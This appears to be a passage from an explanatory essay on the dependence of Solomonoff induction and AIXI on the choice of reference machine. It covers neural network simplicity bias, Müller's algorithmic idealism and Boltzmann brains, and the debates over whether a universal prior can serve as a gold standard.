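The escape works for the probabilities of whole strings but not for predictions, which are ratios of such probabilities and cannot be approximated from below. Suppose a program could approximate a universal prior's predictions from below. It could then be used to build a sequence by writing ones until the approximated probability of another 1 exceeds one half, then writing a 0, and repeating this forever. Each run of ones must end, because a sequence that continued with ones forever would be computable and the predictor would learn it. The resulting sequence is also computable, so the predictor should learn it too. Yet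 before every 0 it gives most of the probability to a 1, which is a contradiction.

A program can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, without indicating when they have settled. Sterkenburg shows that admitting all predictors of this weaker kind doesn't restore universality, because Putnam's argument also applies to them once its construction can use the answers to the halting problem.

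These limits are the same on every reference machine, and they are the source of Neth's dilemma about computable replacements.

### The bias of neural networks

A neural network is computable, so it must have a bias of its own. In 2024 Goldblum and colleagues argued that real-world data and machine-learning models are both biased toward low Kolmogorov complexity. This would explain how one type of model can do well in many fields despite the no-free-lunch theorems.

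Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that an untrained network with random parameters computes a given function with Lempel-Ziv complexity $\tilde K$ with a probability of roughly $2^{-\tilde K}$. According to Sterkenburg, they used a fully connected network and Boolean functions, which assign a yes or a no to each combination of several yes-or-no inputs. The distribution from which they drew the parameters made little difference.

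Such a bias can be very strong. With seven yes-or-no inputs, for example, a function consists of 128 labels, so there are $2^{128}$ functions. Without a bias, each would have probability $2^{-128}$. If the relation holds, a function with a complexity of 20 bits has probability about $2^{-20}$, which is $2^{108}$ times as much.

A network with this prior could escape the uniform average. Suppose that random parameters produce the target 111 three times as often as 110. If training removes the functions that do not fit the data and leaves the others in proportion, a network that has seen two ones will predict a third with probability 3/4. But this is an advantage only if targets like 111 are also more common in the world. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute what Goldblum and colleagues found, but they ask what the complexity is low relative to. They also point out that arguing from the past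 success of networks assumes that past problems are a guide to future ones, which is itself an inductive bias.

Sterkenburg replied to Mingard and colleagues that matching one family of compression methods is not the same as matching "the" universal prior. The family may be wide, since he mentions their remark that other complexity measures give similar results.

The length of a string under Lempel-Ziv compression, which exploits repetition, can far exceed its Kolmogorov complexity. A short program prints the first million binary digits of π, but these digits contain no more repetition than coin flips, so the compressed version is about as long as the original. A universal predictor on an ordinary machine would learn to predict labels that follow these digits, whereas a learner whose prior matched the Lempel-Ziv measure would treat them as noise.

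Sterkenburg recommends asking which kinds of data a network's bias suits. This question is harder to answer for neural networks than for empirical risk minimisation because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, it is disputed whether method and model can be cleanly separated in deep learning. Users don't write down the set of hypotheses, so researchers have to infer the bias from experiments such as the one with random parameters.

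## What do defenders and critics say the dependence costs the framework?

A universal predictor has an inductive bias too, because its reference machine determines which computable patterns it learns first. Some defenders nevertheless think it may solve the problem of induction. Sterkenburg quotes Li and Vitányi, who write in the 2019 edition of their textbook that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution". He contrasts this with what the philosopher Simon Huttegger calls the Bayesian establishment view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires people to have coherent degrees of belief and to update them on evidence, but it leaves the prior free, and no prior is universal because each expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely.

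Hardly anyone disputes the theorems. Defenders and critics disagree about whether errors on limited data matter, whether a prior needs any justification, and whether the theory is for predicting or for acting.

### Do limited data matter?

Leike and Hutter, who criticise AIXI severely for its dependence on the machine, still hold that "compression and prediction work for any choice of UTM" (universal Turing machine). Their reason is that a new machine changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, add that researchers in algorithmic information theory usually regard the choice as insignificant because their theorems hold on every machine. (This is slightly too strong, since a few theorems about prefix complexity hold on some machines and fail on others.)

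They illustrate the point with a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. A run of 1,000 heads is about 400 million times as probable with the second coin, and the ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer. In this sense, two universal priors are more alike than these coins, because the probabilities they give to a string never differ by more than a fixed factor, however long the string is.

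The fixed factor may be enormous, though. Compilers of 300 bits allow a factor of $2^{300}$, and the probabilities under the two coins would differ by that much only after about 10,500 heads in a row. An extra loss of 300 bits is negligible when spread over a million predictions, but a predictor can also incur it in just thirty, by giving a probability of one in a thousand to what happens each time. Thirty bad forecasts in a million matter little to someone who judges a predictor by its long-run average, but they matter to anyone who has to rely on one of them, and nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

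Rathmanner and Hutter reply that background knowledge makes every sequence long. This is a good answer when that knowledge is relevant to the question, but it doesn't help with a hypothesis that agrees with the rest of science until the moment in question.

### Is the machine simply where prior knowledge goes?

Subjective Bayesians don't see the dependence as a flaw. To them, a prior is a person's opinion, people's opinions differ, and choosing a reference machine is one way to express an opinion. Solomonoff came to a similar view in his later writings.

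The lemma Leike and Hutter use to build bad priors also lets someone with definite opinions about a hundred hypotheses give each one a weight arbitrarily close to the one they want, leaving a small remainder for an ordinary universal mixture. The result is still a universal prior, so it will learn any computable pattern that the hundred hypotheses miss.

In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, posted on the LessWrong forum by June 2012, the cryptographer Wei Dai found it confusing that a formal version of Occam's razor has a free parameter, the choice of reference machine. He asked whether this means that complexity is subjective. One commenter answered that every language has some bias. English favours explanations in terms of minds, Turing machines favour discrete systems, and some other language would favour continuous mathematics. The commenter compared the choice to the starting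 point of Newton's method, which solves equations by improving a guess, since people began with ordinary language and eventually built mathematics from it.

The commenter also wanted successful theories to change what counts as simple. The distance between two languages would be the length of an interpreter between them. If Newton's, Maxwell's and Einstein's theories all turned out to be close to some mathematical language, other theories near that language would become more probable. Someone pointed out in reply that this resembles the search for a stationary distribution, the approach that failed for Müller.

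The discussion also contains a simpler remedy, which is to look for one program that outputs the known theories together with the new one. Suppose that three known theories and a new one each take 200 bits on top of a 5,000-bit library for calculus, and that a rival to the new theory takes 1,000 bits and uses no calculus. On its own, the new theory takes 5,200 bits, so the rival is shorter by 4,200. In a joint program, the known theories already require the library, so the new theory adds only 200 bits, which is 800 fewer than the rival adds. Including the known theories therefore changes which of the two is simpler, although the reference machine is the same.

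If the choice of machine reflects a person's opinion, however, so does the resulting measure of simplicity. People also have no opinion about the weights of most hypotheses, so those weights come from the machine alone. Hardly anyone has a view on whether an obscure hypothesis deserves its weight in the binary lambda calculus or its weight in LISP, yet the two could differ by a factor of $2^{100}$ or more. A subjective Bayesian who chose the machine for convenience can still rely on the loss bound, which limits the harm to a predictor whatever the reason for the choice.

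### Accepting only what every machine agrees on

Müller avoids both the arbitrary choice of machine and the appeal to opinion by accepting only predictions that are the same on every universal machine. The obvious objection is that this leaves no numbers to use. Müller answers that people bet successfully anyway by starting from some prior and updating it, and that a physical theory can at best determine which priors are admissible.

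Müller also points to a precedent in physics. In thermodynamics, physicists can describe a gas by a probability distribution in which the energy is fixed or one in which it fluctuates. In many situations the two give the same predictions, and the choice between them is in some sense arbitrary.

The proof of his theorem that regularities tend to persist shows what the programme can deliver. If a regularity can always continue, some computable infinite sequence $z$ preserves it forever, and dominance guarantees that a universal prior gives every beginning of $z$ at least some fixed probability $c$. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the regularity breaks at the next step, given that it has held for $n$ steps. Then

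$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}p_n\le\ln\frac1c .$$

The sum is finite on every machine, so $p_n$ always tends to zero, but the bound depends on the machine. If $z$ has a program of 20 bits on one machine and 320 bits on another, the bound is about 14 on the first and 222 on the second. Müller concedes that the theorem proves less than it seems to, and connects this with Goodman's riddle. "Green" and "grue" are both regularities of the required kind, so the theorem applies to both.

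In July 2026, Müller defended his approach in a joint paper with one of its critics, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. The approach, which Müller calls algorithmic idealism, holds that reality consists fundamentally of first-person states rather than an external world. In its current mathematical version, a string of bits describes each state, and algorithmic probability gives the chance of the next bit. McQueen and Müller specify that the machine must stay the same as new bits arrive. They compare their reliance on machine-independent claims to perturbation theory, an approximation method that works when some quantity is small. Physicists use it successfully without defining how small the quantity must be.

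The paper's main application concerns *Boltzmann brains*, which are brains that random fluctuations assemble for a moment, with false memories. In some cosmological models they vastly outnumber ordinary observers, which seems to imply that anyone with our experiences is probably one of them and should expect to disintegrate. Müller answers that what happens next depends on induction, not on how many observers of each kind exist. Given orderly memories, an orderly future is easier to compress than a chaotic one, so people should expect life to go on as usual.

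Each chaotic future is very improbable, but there are many of them. If the next hundred bits are noise, they can take $2^{100}$ forms, which together have about the same probability as the hypothesis "orderly until now, then random". That hypothesis is longer than "always orderly" mainly by the bits needed to specify "now", about 50 for a memory of $10^{15}$ bits. By this rough estimate, which is not in the paper, the odds against chaos are about $10^{15}$ to one on an ordinary machine.

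On a machine with a short code for a particular moment, the odds that life goes on as usual at that moment could be even, or worse. Müller could reply that if the machine is fixed in advance, at most 1,024 moments can have codes of ten bits or fewer. So on every machine, life will probably go on as usual at almost every moment, but there is no moment at which this is true on all machines.

In another of the paper's examples, surgeons separate the two halves of a patient's brain and put each into a new body. According to McQueen, algorithmic idealism implies that the patient has about an even chance of becoming either person, because the two futures are about equally compressible. But a ten-bit difference in code length between the two futures would make the odds 1,024 to one, and the patient's memories may contain nothing that bears on such an operation. The even chance therefore does not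 hold on every machine.

McQueen asks what the theory's probabilities are about if selves are not among its basic entities. He also asks whether a Boltzmann brain might contain information about its chaotic surroundings, but he doesn't object to the treatment of the machine. Müller grants that he needs to clarify what the probabilities mean, partly because other people can't in general check them by repeating an experiment, as they can in quantum theory.

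The paper also admits that the theory "does not quite give you concrete numbers". It advises people to choose a prior, ideally long before an exotic situation arises, and to update it as they learn. Anyone who has to make a decision is then in the same position as a subjective Bayesian, although Müller holds that the chances themselves are objective.

### Is the theory an ideal to approximate?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, in which philosophers look for norms of rationality that no real person could satisfy but that people can approach. Approximations to Solomonoff's ideal improve as the limit on computation steps rises, and one could see the progress of machine learning, as computing resources grow, as movement toward that ideal.

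The argument that the ideal is worth approaching resembles one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. He accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but he hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. Sterkenburg finds his own version unconvincing, but the loss bound for a mixture of all computable predictors comes close to achieving Reichenbach's aim. The bound requires the competing methods to be computable, but not nature. The mixture itself is not computable, so nobody could use it.

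Sterkenburg considers the gold standard both as a description of machine learning and as advice. As a description, it excludes nothing, because any computable method approximates some Solomonoff predictor, given a suitable machine and suitable limits. He relates this to an older complaint that Bayesianism is empty because one can present any conclusion after the fact as the result of Bayesian inference.

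A defender can reply that the machine must be fixed first, as in the invariance theorem. Once it is fixed, predictions computed with higher and higher step limits approach those of the ideal, while a rule that ignores its data forever does not. This answers the charge of emptiness in the long run, but not at any particular step limit.

To see why, take an ordinary machine $U$ and build a machine $V$ that first reads one extra bit. After a 0, $V$ copies the rest of its input. After a 1, it waits for a trillion steps and then runs the rest on $U$. Waiting doesn't change what a program eventually prints, so the exact prior of $V$ is

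$$M_V(x)=\tfrac12\,2^{-\ell(x)}+\tfrac12\,M_U(x),$$

and a predictor that uses it loses at most one bit more than a predictor that uses $U$. If we stop every program after a billion steps, however, only the copying programs have printed anything. They make both values of the next bit equally probable, so on any sequence that fits within the limit this approximation learns nothing. $V$ is a close approximation to $U$ as an ideal and useless in practice, and a designer can make the wait as long as they like.

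The advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor leaves out what a user most needs to know because, as Sterkenburg points out, the theory supports infinitely many such predictors equally and doesn't determine which approximations are better in the short run. He argues that this leaves little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible in the prior, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Arguments for a particular machine or approximation would be useful, but he thinks they would look much like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

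The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues makes a universal predictor a meaningful benchmark once a machine and a body of background knowledge have been chosen. Sterkenburg's objection then applies to that choice.

Wei Dai had a different reason for doubting that any formal prior could be the ideal. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* he takes an arbitrary probability distribution $P$ and considers the smallest whole number to which $P$ gives a probability below some extremely small threshold. This description of the number is short, so a universal prior shouldn't make the number so improbable, but $P$ does, whichever distribution it is.

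One commenter objected that no program can compute the number from this description, so Solomonoff's theory doesn't treat it as simple. Dai replied that physics might be uncomputable, in which case someone might build a device that finds the number. He thought a correct account of induction should allow for that. Since the argument applies to every distribution, agreeing on a reference machine wouldn't answer it.

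Dai also asked, more modestly, whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other agent people might build, even if some of its beliefs were wrong. For an agent, the answer depends heavily on the reference machine.

### What is left of AIXI?

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence" because it depends on the choice of reference machine. The concession is significant because Hutter invented AIXI. They add that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for artificial intelligence.

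Sterkenburg's objection is more damaging to AIXI than to Solomonoff prediction. An arbitrary predictor can be presented as an approximation to Solomonoff's only by truncating the calculation, and the exact predictors all share the valuable property of learning every computable sequence. With AIXI, no truncation is needed, because any computable policy, including doing nothing, is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of an exact AIXI on some machine. Even a perfect implementation could therefore do almost nothing.

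The main property AIXI keeps on every reference machine is that it learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. It also remains a precise definition of the best behaviour relative to a given prior, which, for a subjective Bayesian, is all one can ask of a theory of rational action.

One could also restrict the priors. Leike and Hutter mention Shane Legg and Joel Veness's 2013 suggestion to use a "symmetric" prior, under which an agent that acts at random has an intelligence score of one half. One way to get such a prior is to give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward $r$ becomes $1-r$.

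This weakens the simplest dogmatic prior, because the environment that punishes every departure from a policy is now paired with one that rewards every departure. Departing then has an expected value of about one half, and AIXI follows the policy only if it expects the policy to earn more than that.

But a designer can get round the restriction with an environment that punishes departures from the policy if the first reward was above one half and rewards them if it was below. As long as the environment otherwise copies a symmetric mixture, it is its own mirror image, so the prior stays symmetric. An agent whose first reward is above one half will then obey the policy, much as it would under the original dogmatic prior.

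A subjective Bayesian can accept even this. The agent that never leaves its corner acts rationally given its beliefs, and the people who gave it beliefs that nobody holds made the mistake. But those people must then recognise such beliefs in a machine before they use it, and no general test exists. A machine could run an unrelated program first and add the threats only if that program halts, so a test that always detected the threats would solve the halting problem.
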